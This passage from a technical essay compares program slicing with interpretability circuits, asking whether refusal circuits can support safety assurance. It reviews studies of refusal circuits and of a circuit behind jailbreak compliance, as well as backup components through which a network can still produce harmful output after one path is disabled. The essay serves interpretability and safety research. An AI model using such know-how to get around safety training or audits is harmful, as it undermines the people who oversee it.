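To prove safety, the first condition need only limit how far the circuit underestimates the harm. But both conditions must hold for every input in the range. Testing a few thousand prompts establishes neither the circuit's maximum score nor a tolerance, because an untested input could produce a higher score or a larger error.

The rule needs a graded score, because a yes-or-no label can't match to within a margin. For whole replies, the score could be the probability that the judge labels the reply harmful, taken over the model's random choices of tokens.

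### What averages and samples allow

Published studies usually report the average error and rarely the maximum, but an average supports a much weaker conclusion. By Markov's inequality, if a quantity is never negative, the fraction of cases in which it reaches some level a is at most its average divided by a. If the average error is 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.3, then up to 0.01/0.3, or about 3.3 percent, of prompts could break it.

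A circuit could match its network perfectly on 29 prompts out of 30, be wrong by 0.3 on the last, and have an average error of exactly 0.01. At that rate, the margin rule could offer no protection on about 33,000 of every million requests. To guarantee from the average error alone that no more than 1 prompt in 10,000 breaks the tolerance, that average would have to be 0.00003 or less.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu called a circuit faithful if it recovered at least 85 percent of the difference in average log-odds of refusal between the full model (4.94) and the model with its refusal direction erased (−12.64). A circuit could therefore miss 15 percent of that difference, or 2.6, and still pass. A shortfall of that size would lower the odds of opening with a refusal from about 140 to 1 to about 10 to 1. Because the score comes from averages, the error on a particular prompt could be much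 larger.

Testing for disagreements directly has limits too. Suppose researchers draw 1,000 prompts at random and find none on which the circuit and network differ by more than the tolerance. If the true rate of such prompts were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent, so researchers can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 0.3 percent. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, so lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts with no disagreements, and 1 in a million takes about 3 million. These figures apply only to prompts from the same source as the sample, so they don't cover prompts chosen by someone trying to make the model misbehave.

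Many circuit studies report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Pinsker's inequality converts it into a difference in probability:

> d ≤ √(KL / 2)

Here d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of next tokens, and the KL divergence uses natural logarithms. The inequality also holds for averages over prompts, so if the divergence averages 0.0002, d averages at most 0.01. By Markov's inequality, d then exceeds 0.3 on at most 3.3 percent of prompts, as before. Applying Markov's inequality directly to the divergence gives a better bound. Whenever d exceeds 0.3, the divergence exceeds 2 × 0.3², or 0.18, which can happen on at most 0.0002/0.18, or about 0.1 percent, of prompts. With an average divergence of 0.05, though, this bound rises to 28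 percent.

Rare harms require extremely small divergences. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that two probabilities on a prompt differ by no more than 1 in 10,000 only if the divergence on that prompt is at most 0.00000002.

KL divergence also depends on which model comes first. Suppose the network gives a harmful token a probability of 1 percent and the circuit gives it one in a million. The divergence could be as low as 0.01 if it is weighted by the circuit's probabilities, because the circuit almost never produces the token, but it would be at least 0.08 if weighted by the network's. The second version is more useful for safety because it penalises a circuit more heavily for missing something that the network does.

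### A circuit that always refuses

*SafeEvo*, posted in October 2026, shows that a circuit can behave differently from the full network when the criterion doesn't refer to that network. Its tiny circuits refused every harmful query in the test, while the full models refused only 48 percent (Llama-3-8B), 35 percent (Qwen-2.5-7B) and 16 percent (Mistral-7B).

The researchers found each circuit by training a mask, a set of on-off switches for the neurons in the feed-forward layers. The mask did not cover attention heads, which all stayed on. Training pushed the circuit to be small and to produce a supplied refusal to each harmful prompt, and it pushed the rest of the network to produce a supplied harmful answer to the same prompt. The training objective did not compare the circuit's reply with the original model's, so the circuit was pushed to refuse even prompts that the original model would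 have answered.

All 100 training prompts were harmful, and the paper reports no test of the isolated circuits on harmless requests. A program that always printed "I can't help with that" would have scored 100 percent on the reported test.

The Llama and Mistral circuits refuse every one of these queries, so they can't be used to tell which ones the full models will refuse. Predictions based on the Llama circuit would be correct for 48 percent of the queries. Predictions based on the Mistral circuit would be correct for 16 percent, whereas guessing that the model always complies would be correct for 84 percent.

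The 100 percent figure comes from a small test. An appendix describes it as a 50-prompt diagnostic, but a rate such as 48.04 percent can't come from 50 prompts, so the number of prompts is unclear. If it was 50, the results are compatible with a circuit that complies up to about 6 percent of the time.

The paper has stronger evidence that the selected neurons matter to the full models. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, ablating the circuits cut the refusal rate from between 36 and 61 percent to below 1 percent. Ablating the same number of random neurons left it between 23 and 42 percent. This shows that the models need the selected neurons to refuse, but not that those neurons alone determine when the models refuse.

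Repeated searches on the same model also found quite different circuits, with an average overlap of 0.26 (the neurons in both circuits divided by the neurons in either). Yet ablating a single circuit almost eliminated refusal, which suggests that they are not independent refusal circuits, since the others should then have kept working. Perhaps the circuits share an essential core, or perhaps training the mask partly creates the behaviour it is supposed to find. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* offers some support for the second possibility, citing earlier work in which similar masks performed well on vision tasks even when the underlying network was untrained and had random weights.

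Comparing the circuit's replies with the full model's would expose a circuit that always refuses. A suitable criterion would be whether the circuit refuses when the full model refuses and answers when it answers, measured on prompts that the model refuses, harmful prompts that it answers, and harmless prompts. The always-refusing circuit would fail on the last two groups.

### Creating refusal by removing neurons

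In *Faithfulness to Refusal* (July 2026), Eswar, Seth and colleagues also produced more refusal by removing parts of a model, but they kept most of the network and were explicit about what the result establishes. They audited selectors, the methods researchers use to rank neurons by importance, to find out whether the highly ranked neurons cause the behaviour. (A "neuron" here is one row of a weight matrix.)

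For each of five kinds of harmful request, the team used 64 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to find neurons that pushed the model towards compliance on the harmful prompt but not on the harmless one. They set those neurons to zero and tested the edited model on 500 new harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best methods for selecting neurons raised the refusal rate for hate and crime prompts to between 82 and 95 percent. The unedited model had refused 49 percent of the hate prompts, its highest rate in any category. The edited model refused at most 8 percent of the harmless prompts.

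To test whether the choice of neurons mattered, a control experiment zeroed the same number of neurons in each layer but picked them at random. On crime, the original edited model refused 93 percent of harmful prompts, while the randomly edited models refused 26 percent on average. On medical requests, the figures were 77 percent and 0.3 percent.

The audit also shows that getting the same ranking repeatedly is poor evidence that it is right. One selector, which ranks neurons by activity, gave nearly the same order however many samples the team used. But zeroing the neurons it ranked highest cut refusal of hate prompts from 49 to 12 percent.

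Eswar and colleagues claim only that removing the neurons they selected was enough to create refusal, and that removing random neurons was not. They don't claim that the selected neurons are necessary or that they are the model's own mechanism. Two of the successful selectors shared only 3 to 6 percent of their top neurons, so there are evidently many ways to produce the effect. The edited model has a different refusal rate from the original, so it can't stand in for it.

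The researchers acknowledge a weakness in how they measured refusal. They chose neurons using the first tokens of typical refusals, and the classifier that judged the replies is sensitive to refusal phrasing. A model that had learned only to start its replies like refusals could meet both criteria. They argue that this is unlikely because the edits also worked on SorryBench, a set of harmful requests covering 45 other categories. But testing new topics doesn't rule it out if the same classifier judges the replies. The researchers say the decisive check would be to use a judge exposed to more varied refusals.

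As a side effect, the edits raised the refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, from 30 percent to between 57 and 88 percent. A criterion based only on harmful prompts would not have measured this increase.

### Removing a circuit for one token

*Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite behaviour. It looks for the circuit that makes Llama-2-7B-chat start an affirmative answer to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The workshop paper went online in August 2026.

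The team used 100 jailbreak prompts to find the circuit and 50 to test it. Their criterion was either the first token of the reply or its first three tokens. They kept the 5 percent of about 1.6 million connections that best reproduced those tokens. To test the circuit's role, they ablated it while the model produced the first token and then let the intact model write the rest.

With the circuit from the three-token criterion, the model refused 48 percent of jailbreaks about hacking and stealing and 80 percent of a more general set. A model given a random first token refused 28 and 30 percent, respectively, but this comparison doesn't show what the unmodified model would have done. The abstract says that the method reduces successful attacks by up to 80 percent, but in the results 80 percent is the refusal rate, which is 50 percentage points higher than with the random token.

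The experiment suits its criterion because the circuit is removed only for the token it is supposed to explain. When the researchers removed it for the whole reply, the model wrote nonsense. This suggests that the 5 percent includes connections the model needs for writing in general. A criterion based on a few opening tokens would not separate these from connections specific to jailbreaks.

Using the circuit as a detector would also require knowing how the ablated model responds to ordinary prompts. Mehrbod and colleagues did not test other tasks, and they report that the ablated model often began with repeated tokens and almost always collapsed to the same output. If it started ordinary replies the same way, the method would flag harmless requests along with jailbreaks. They report the method's success rate on jailbreaks but not its false alarm rate.

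### What the circuit is for

None of these studies meets the conditions of the margin rule, but some uses of a circuit don't need them. The least demanding use is generating hypotheses about where to look or what to change. In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) located a refusal circuit using only the first position of the reply, then adjusted the weights inside it, typically less than 5 percent of the model. They tested whole replies from the complete edited model with two classifiers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusal rate rose from 42 to 75 percent on requests involving crime, but only from 1.2 to 1.4 percent on harmless prompts. These results would stand even if the circuit matched the network poorly, because they came from the edited network itself. A first-token score or an internal direction is therefore good enough for generating hypotheses.

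Searching for failures requires more of a circuit. The criterion should be harm in the whole reply, and the circuit's score has to vary with the network's from prompt to prompt. A circuit that always refuses would be useless because it would never flag anything. The two scores don't have to match exactly, though. Suppose the network fails on 100 of a million prompts, and a circuit flags 10,000 prompts that include 90 of the failures. Researchers could check those 10,000 on the full network, find the 90 and discard the false alarms. This would be worthwhile if the circuit took less compute to run than the network or were easier to analyse.

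To explain how the network produces a behaviour, a circuit should match the network's internal values at each step of the explanation, as well as its output. Reps and Yang's theorem guarantees this match for a slice, but only on the prompts in question. Steering experiments, which push a model's internal state in a chosen direction, don't establish it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu steered their model away from refusal and cut its refusal rate from 98 to 3 percent. When the push could travel only through a circuit of 8,000 connections, the rate still fell to 9 percent. They caution that a circuit that carries an outside push is not necessarily the one the model uses without it.

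Assurance, the claim that the network will not cause a specified harm, is the most demanding use. It requires a criterion that covers harm in the whole reply, a proved limit on how far the circuit's score can fall below the network's, and a proved maximum for the circuit's score. All three must hold over the full range of inputs.

Interpretability researchers disagree about which of these uses to aim for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the Google DeepMind interpretability team's move away from complete reverse-engineering and towards problems where it can measure progress on today's models. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and steering, and developing new ones only when those fail. A companion post argues that interpretability can have a significant impact without near-complete understanding, and gives explaining a model's harmful action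 as one possible use. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that safety needs a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. Nanda sees no realistic prospect of interpretability providing robust guarantees.

Leo Gao argues the opposite in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao wants circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and compares them to a software debugger, which can reveal wrong assumptions that would otherwise take a programmer many experiments to find. Gao argues that methods that work for reasons nobody understands may fail without warning on future models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports progress on simple behaviours in models trained from the start to have few connections, and calls the approach a very ambitious bet.

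One objection in reply to Gao's post is that anyone who answers a question about a network must also rule out hidden structure elsewhere that would invalidate the answer. Self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one, makes this hard in practice. The same problem arises in assurance, which requires that the rest of the network not add harm that is absent from the circuit.

The two sides disagree less about what circuits can do now. Gao writes that the strongest available tests give every existing interpretability technique a score of "precisely zero", and sees this as a reason to keep improving the techniques. The pragmatists think the lack of guarantees is a reason to focus on other uses. On either view, the refusal circuits found so far can suggest where to look in a network, but they can't support a claim that the network is safe.

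## Data and control dependence inside a network

Once a criterion is chosen, a slicer finds the statements that can affect it by tracing data dependence and control dependence between statements. Data dependence occurs throughout a neural network. Only one common type of language model has control dependence, in the programmer's sense, within a forward pass, but other parts of a network play a similar role by determining which information reaches the output. A circuit that omits those parts can contain all the right information and still give the wrong answer.

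### Tracing backwards from the criterion

A statement s is data dependent on a statement t if t assigns a value to a variable, s uses that variable, and the program can get from t to s without reassigning the variable in between. In the sum-and-product program, line 10 prints `product`, so it is data dependent on line 7, which multiplies `product` by `i`. It is also data dependent on line 4, which sets `product` to 1, because the loop might not run.

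Control dependence concerns whether a statement runs. In the usual definition, a statement s is control dependent on a test p if one outcome of p guarantees that s will run, while the other lets the program finish without running it. Lines 6, 7 and 8 are control dependent on the loop test in line 5, but line 10 is not, because it runs whatever the outcome of the test.

To slice for `product` at line 10, the slicer looks up what line 10 depends on, then what those lines depend on, and so on:

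```
      statement                  data dependence    control dependence

10    print product              4, 7               none
 7    product = product * i      2, 4, 7, 8         5
 8    i = i + 1                  2, 8               5
 5    while i <= n               1, 2, 8            5 (earlier passes)
```

Lines 1, 2 and 4 depend on nothing, so the search stops there, and the slice is lines 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10. A slicer that followed only data dependence would miss line 5, and also line 1, which only line 5 depends on. In the resulting program, the multiplication would run once and the output would be 1 for every input.

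Theorists have proposed several definitions of control dependence, which differ mainly in how they treat endless loops. Danicic, Barraclough and colleagues (2011), in *A unifying theory of control dependence*, proved that the existing definitions fall into two families. A slice built with the weak family may continue past a point where the original program loops forever, while a slice built with the strong family loops forever there too. In each family, any starting set of statements has a unique smallest set that contains it and is closed under control dependence, and the paper gives efficient algorithms for finding that set. Circuit searches have no such unique answer, as the differing circuits in *SafeEvo* show.

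In 1990 Andy Podgurski and Lori Clarke distinguished two kinds of dependence between program statements. One statement is semantically dependent on another if changing what the second computes could change how the first behaves. It is syntactically dependent if a chain of data and control dependences links the two. They proved that semantic dependence requires syntactic dependence, as long as the definition of control dependence takes endless loops into account. A slicer that keeps every syntactic dependence therefore can't miss a semantic one, but it may keep too much. In `y = x - x`, for example, `y` depends on `x` syntactically but not semantically.

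### Almost everything reaches the output

The same procedure works on a transformer, in principle. Suppose the criterion is the logit of one token at the end of the prompt. Every attention head and feed-forward layer adds its output to the running vector at the last position, and the model computes the logit from that vector, so all of them go into the slice. The heads also read the vectors of earlier tokens, so the components that wrote to those vectors go into the slice too.

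The slice for a single logit at the last position includes every component of the network. It leaves out only the last layer's outputs at earlier positions, which the logit doesn't depend on. The attention heads and feed-forward layer that produce those outputs also run at the last position, so they stay in the slice.

This slice is sound but too large to be useful. *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks* reports the same problem in image classifiers, where almost every neuron affects every output. Models trained to have few connections, like those in OpenAI's work on sparse circuits, should give smaller slices, because a connection with a weight of exactly zero creates no dependence. In an ordinary model hardly any weights are exactly zero, so getting a small circuit requires discarding connections that have some effect.

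### Cutting by contribution

*Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks* presents NNSlicer, an early tool that attempted to do this. NNSlicer works on convolutional networks, a kind of image classifier, and has three phases.

In the profiling phase, NNSlicer runs the network on all its training images and records each neuron's average value. In the forward phase, it runs the images of interest and records how far each neuron departs from its average. The backward phase starts from the chosen output neurons and works towards the input. At each neuron n that computes a weighted sum, it scores every incoming connection i:

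> contributionᵢ = C × Δy × wᵢΔxᵢ

Here C is the contribution already assigned to n, Δy is n's difference from its average, wᵢ is the weight of the connection, and Δxᵢ is the difference from average of the neuron at the other end. NNSlicer adds only the sign of each score to the running totals for that connection and that neuron. The connections and neurons with non-zero totals form the slice.

A threshold, θ, keeps the slice small. At each neuron, NNSlicer ignores the smallest contributions as long as their combined effect, as a share of the neuron's value, stays below θ. Suppose θ is 5 percent and a neuron with a value of 4 has three inputs with weighted departures of 2, 1 and 0.1. Ignoring the last input would change the value by 0.1/4, or 2.5 percent, which is allowed. Ignoring the last two would change it by 27.5 percent, so NNSlicer keeps the second input.

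The results were useful for engineering. When the researchers cut a classifier down to a few chosen categories, it was still around 80 percent accurate on them after losing 55 percent of its weights, with no retraining. Slices also helped detect images altered to fool the classifier. The detector caught all the altered images in the tests, and 83 percent of the images it flagged were altered.

But the threshold removes the soundness guarantee. A slicer that follows syntactic dependence omits only what cannot affect the criterion, whereas NNSlicer also omits what had little effect on the chosen images. A contribution that changes a neuron's value by 2.5 percent on one image might double it on another. Small omissions also add up, since a thousand ignored contributions of 0.001 come to 1. Restoring a guarantee would require proving a limit on the combined effect of everything omitted, for every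 input in the stated range.

Measuring departures from an average also misses steps that are necessary but never vary. In the sum-and-product program, line 2 always sets `i` to 1, so its departure from average is always zero and it would be assigned no contribution, even though the program can't compute the product without it.

### What plays the part of control dependence

An ordinary transformer performs the same operations in the same order on every prompt of a given length, so no step in its forward pass is control dependent on another. (The loop that generates text does have a control dependence, because the choice of an end token determines whether another forward pass runs.) Still, some values in the network act more like the test in an `if` statement than like a quantity added to a total.

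An `if` statement can shut out part of a program entirely, and the result can change abruptly when the test comes out differently. The nearest equivalents in a network share these features to different degrees:

| | Can it shut out a part entirely? | Can the output jump? |
|---|---|---|
| `if` statement | Yes | Yes |
| Expert routing | Yes | Yes |
| ReLU | Yes | No |
| Attention | Almost | No |
| Normalisation | No | No |

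The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a function that many networks apply to each neuron. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so it behaves exactly like the program branch "if x ≥ 0 then x, else 0". *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses this fact to translate ReLU networks into ordinary programs with branches. For a particular image, an engineer can then write down the path condition, which is the set of constraints on the input under which every ReLU takes the same branch as it does for that image.

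ReLU is less like an ordinary `if` statement at the boundary where the condition changes. *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025) points out that ReLU's two branches have to agree there, and both give zero. An ordinary `if` can return 5 on one side and 500 on the other. ReLU also adds little difficulty to slicing, because it tests the same number it passes on, so tracing data dependence also picks up the condition. GPT-2 uses a smoothed version of ReLU with no sharp boundary.

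Normalisation is less like a branch. It rescales the running vector to a standard size before a component reads it. In a simplified version, the model divides the vector by its length. If the vector is (3, 4), its length is 5, and a component that reads only the first number gets 3/5, or 0.6. Removing whatever wrote the 4 leaves (3, 0), which has length 3, so the component gets 1. Its input rises by two thirds, even though it never reads the second number. Every component affects all later ones in this way, but only by changing the scale.

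### How attention selects

An attention head's output depends on three things: a query computed from the current token's vector, and a key and a value computed from the vector of each token that the head can read. The head compares the query with each key to get a score s, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

> weightⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The output is the average of the values using these weights. Values are usually vectors, but single numbers are enough to show the effect. Suppose a head reads two tokens with scores of 4 and 0, and their values are 1 and 3. The weights are 0.982 and 0.018, so the output is

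> 0.982 × 1 + 0.018 × 3 ≈ 1.04.

If we remove the query by setting it to zero, both scores become zero, the weights become equal and the output is 2.0. The output has almost doubled, although the two values have not changed. If the original scores had been swapped, the output before removing the query would have been 2.96.

The closest thing to attention in an ordinary program is looking up an entry in a list, as in `x = values[j]`. A slicer counts `j` as a data dependence of `x` because the statement reads it. By the same rule, a slice that includes an attention head must include whatever determines its query and keys, as well as its values. If a pruned circuit keeps a head but loses the components that determine its query, the head may no longer attend to the right token.

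Anthropic's researchers ran into this problem with attribution graphs, diagrams that trace which internal features led a model to a particular output. They treated each head's attention weights as fixed to keep the calculations simple. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, say that this makes the graphs useless for many prompts. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". A graph made this way showed a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which revealed that the model copied the name but not why it attended to that word.

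Kamath and colleagues broke each attention score down into pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key. In the relevant heads, the scores came from a general preference for names and a specific match with names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature only in the keys, leaving the values unchanged, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic aunt names. This is direct evidence that the keys determined which name the model copied. The method explains individual scores better than the competition between them, since a token's attention weight also depends on the other tokens' scores.

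Fixing the attention weights is like recording which branch a program took and deleting the test that chose it. The record is accurate for that run, but it can't be used to predict what the program would do if the test came out differently.

### The indirect-object circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small depends heavily on this kind of selection. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it works roughly as follows:

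1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Another group, called induction heads, arrives at the same information by a different route.
2. At the last word, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. They write it where the next group computes its queries.
3. Three name mover heads, also at the last word, use those queries to attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They copy the name they attend to into the output.

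To test the second step, the team replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with their output on a sentence with unrelated names, but only along the path to the name movers' queries. The name movers then attended more to the first "John".

Tracing only the values back from the output would show that the name movers copied "Mary" from the word "Mary". Of the circuit's 26 heads, 13 write names directly to the output: the three name movers, two heads that lower the right answer's score and eight backups. In Wang and colleagues' account, the other 13 affect the answer by influencing where the name movers attend. Tracing values alone would therefore miss half the circuit, including everything that makes it choose "Mary" over "John".

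Those missing heads are also the ones needed to predict an error. Since the model avoids repeated names, Wang and colleagues repeated both names by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the original. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent on the original sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 percent, so the added length did not cause the errors.

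### A real branch

Many recent language models contain real branches. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) describes layers that replace the single feed-forward network with a collection of them, called experts, and a gate, or router, that selects which experts to use for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, selects eight of 256 experts in each such layer. The others don't run, so each expert is control dependent, in the programmer's sense, on the router's scores.

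A tiny change in the router's scores can also make the output jump, because it can switch the input to a different expert, and two experts generally compute different functions. A ReLU causes no such jump because its two pieces have the same value at the boundary.

In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced selected experts in Qwen3.6 and Google's Gemma4 and measured the change in each model's preference between two answers to a multiple-choice question. They compared the measured changes with predictions from derivatives, which estimate the effect of a change from the local slope and curvature of the output. Circuit researchers often use such estimates to decide which components to examine.

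Nearly all the prediction error came from later layers switching experts. On Qwen, the average error fell from 0.0553 to 0.00025 when the researchers reran the test and forced later layers to use the same experts as in the original run. On Gemma, it fell from 0.1215 to 0.0014. The replacements still had over 90 percent of their original effect on average, so the error did not fall merely because there was less to predict. Taking derivatives at twenty points instead of five made almost no difference.

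Xu and colleagues also built a predictor that estimates the effect of the switches. It cut the error by 22 to 63 percent, depending on the model and question set. For now it takes more computation than running the altered model, and they tested it only on replacements in three layers at the last position of the prompt.

Dropping components whose contribution falls below a threshold is especially risky in mixture-of-experts models. Suppose two experts are competing for the last of eight places, with router scores of 2.01 and 2.00. A component that adds 0.02 to the first score looks negligible, but without it the other expert runs. A researcher can avoid the problem by fixing the choice of experts, which leaves a simpler network to analyse, but conclusions about that network apply only to inputs on which the full model would choose the same experts.

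### Steps that did nothing but could have

Tracing what happened in a run can also miss a test whose branch the program did not take. This fragment is a simplified version of a bug in the compression program gzip:

```
 1    save_name = false             (the bug: should be true)
 2    flags = 0
 3    if save_name:
 4        flags = 1
 5    print flags
```

The program prints 0 when it should print 1. A dynamic slice, which traces only the dependences that occurred in this run, contains lines 2 and 5. Line 4 never ran, so no traced dependence links the output to the test in line 3 or to the mistake in line 1.

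Gyimóthy, Beszédes and Forgács, in *An Efficient Relevant Slicing Method for Debugging*, describe an algorithm for relevant slices, which also include statements that did not affect the result but could have done so if they had come out differently. The idea depends on a third relation, potential dependence. According to Zhang, Tallam and colleagues, in *Towards Locating Execution Omission Errors*, a statement u that uses a variable potentially depends on a test p if:

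- p runs before u;
- u is not control dependent on p;
- the value that u uses was assigned before p;
- a different assignment could have reached u if p had gone the other way.

Line 5 meets all four conditions with respect to line 3, so the relevant slice contains lines 1, 2, 3 and 5, including the bug.

The "could have" criterion is broad enough to admit false dependences. In the real gzip code, the analysis also adds a test that has no effect on the output, and each false dependence can bring in more. Zhang and colleagues proposed checking each dependence by rerunning the program with the test's outcome reversed, and adding the dependence if the value at u changes. This is essentially an intervention like those that interpretability researchers perform on networks, and it likewise requires one extra run for every dependence checked.

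### Dormant components

The eight backup heads in the indirect-object circuit are the best-known components of this kind. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the circuit's preference for the right name fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying.

A small example shows why such heads are hard to find. Suppose a primary component writes p = 1 to the output and a backup writes max(0, 1 − 2p). With the primary in place, the backup writes 0. It still writes 0 if p changes slightly, and removing it doesn't change the output, so it looks like a component that always writes 0. If the primary is removed, p becomes 0 and the backup writes 1, which restores the original output.

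Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that no score based on a component's activity, its derivative and the effect of removing it alone from the intact model can always tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method instead measures the effect of removing each component twice, once with the primary components present and once without them, and looks for effects that grow. On the indirect-object circuit, it ranked a documented backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score from the intact model and 50 percent for guessing. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 percent, so the backups seem to respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

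Some redundant components are always active. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, compare them to an OR gate, which gives the same result if either input is on. Most circuit searches start with the intact network and remove connections one at a time. With an OR gate, removing the first input has no effect, so the search discards it and then has to keep the second. The circuit can then match the network's output while containing only one of the two paths. A search that starts with corrupted activity and restores connections one at a time finds both paths, but tends to miss parts of AND gates, which need all their inputs at once. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two searches.

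Refusal may have similar backup features. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Jie and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of redundant features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed.

It is not settled that backups really are dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they push against the primary component all along, and that removing the primary merely releases this pressure. The team varied the strength of a primary signal, λ, from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the opposite signal), in models judging whether statements were true. The contribution of a later component r roughly followed a straight line:

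> contribution = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

If γᵣ is negative, the component supports the right answer more, or opposes it less, as the primary signal weakens. A component that switched on only after the signal was lost would have produced a flat line followed by a rise. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Of ten heads tested in the indirect-object circuit, seven fitted the pattern, all with negative slopes.

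If Ahmad and colleagues are right, many backups are ordinary data dependences that a trace of the intact network would include. Gong and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this, because the best intact-model score did better than guessing. But whether or not Ahmad and colleagues are right, a search that keeps only components with a large positive contribution would drop a backup.

A circuit that omits a backup component can still match the full network on prompts where the backup produces no output. The omission matters on prompts where the primary component fails to respond, and when someone uses the circuit to predict the effect of changing the network. For example, if a model has two paths to a harmful answer and the circuit contains only one, disabling that path makes the circuit harmless, but the network can still produce the answer through the other path.

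Wang and colleagues proposed testing a circuit's completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full network and checking that the two still behave alike. Their circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the sets that would cause the most disagreement, they found some whose removal made the two differ by 87 percent of the network's original preference for the right name. Trying every set is impractical because GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which allow about 487,000 different sets of three alone.

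## Which inputs a circuit speaks for

A circuit that lacks a dormant backup can match its network on one prompt and fail to match it on another, so a claim about a circuit is incomplete without the inputs it covers. Software engineers distinguish three kinds of program slice by the inputs on which the slice must match the original program. A static slice, the kind Weiser defined, must match on every input for which the original finishes. A dynamic slice must match on only one input, and a conditioned slice must match on every input that meets a stated condition.

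### One input, some inputs or all of them

Dynamic slicing began as a debugging technique. Korel and Laski (1988), in *Dynamic Program Slicing*, observed that a programmer looking for a bug usually has one failed run and wants to know what went wrong in it. Their slicing criterion consists of an input, a point in the run, and the variables of interest at that point. On that input, the slice must execute the same sequence of statements as the original program, minus the deleted ones, up to that point, where the variables must have the same values as in the original.

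One example is a 15-line program that sorts a list of numbers. Given the list (2, 4), the dynamic slice for the second number has two lines, one that reads the list and one that prints it. The list is already in order, so the sorting code never changes the second number. On the list (4, 2), the full program would print 4 in second place, but the slice would print 2.

Canfora, Cimitile and De Lucia introduced conditioned slices in *Conditioned Program Slicing* (1998). The condition is a logical formula about the input variables, such as x > 0. This example is adapted from Harman, Hierons and colleagues, in *Pre/Post Conditioned Slicing*:

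```
      full program         slice for x          slice for x when x > 0

 1    x = input            x = input            x = input
 2    y = 2 * x            y = 2 * x            y = 2 * x
 3    if y > x:            if y > x:            if y > x:
 4        x = x + 1            x = x + 1            x = x + 1
 5        y = y * y
      else:                else:
 6        x = x * 2            x = x * 2
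 7        y = y - x
 8    print x              print x              print x
```

When x is positive, 2x is greater than x, so line 6 never runs and the conditioned slice can leave it out. On an input of −1, the full program prints −2 but the conditioned slice prints −1.

To remove line 6, a slicing tool has to prove that no positive input can reach it. Harman and colleagues describe a tool that uses a theorem prover for this. No prover can settle every such question, so their method keeps any statement it can't prove unreachable.

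### How the three kinds are related

Binkley, Danicic and colleagues (2004) showed in *Formalizing executable dynamic and forward slicing* that the relationship between static, conditioned and dynamic slices is less simple than it appears. A static slice matches on every input, so it might be expected to be a conditioned slice for any condition and a dynamic slice for any input, but Korel and Laski's criterion combines three separate requirements. The team developed the theory in *A Formalisation of the Relationship between Forms of Program Slicing* (2006), and Kiss, a member of the team, set out the proofs in a doctoral thesis, *Program Code Analysis and Manipulation* (2008).

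The slice may have to match the original on one input or on all of them, and at one execution of the chosen statement or at every execution. It may or may not have to follow the same path as the original through the statements it retains. These three choices give eight forms of slicing. If the path doesn't matter, then, as expected, a slice that is valid for a set of inputs is also valid for any subset of them.

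Korel and Laski required a slice to follow the same path as the original program, and some static slices don't. In an example from Kiss, a program sets `x` to 1 and then to 2, tests whether `x` is greater than 1, and sets `y` to 1 in both branches. Deleting the second assignment to `x` makes the program take the other branch, but `y` is still 1. The result is a valid static slice for `y`, but not a dynamic slice in Korel and Laski's sense.

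Kiss also proved that every smallest slice under a strict requirement contains a smallest slice under a looser one, so relaxing the requirements can shrink the smallest slices. If something similar holds for networks, a circuit may be small partly because the researchers used a narrow range of prompts, and not because the behaviour is simple.

By this classification, a circuit found on a set of prompts is at best a dynamic slice for each of those prompts, and usually only approximates one. A safety property also covers prompts that nobody has run, so reasoning about it requires a static slice, or a conditioned slice whose condition includes every prompt the property covers. Testing more prompts produces more dynamic slices and, if the prompts are a random sample, an upper bound on how often the circuit fails on similar prompts.

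### A network with a trigger

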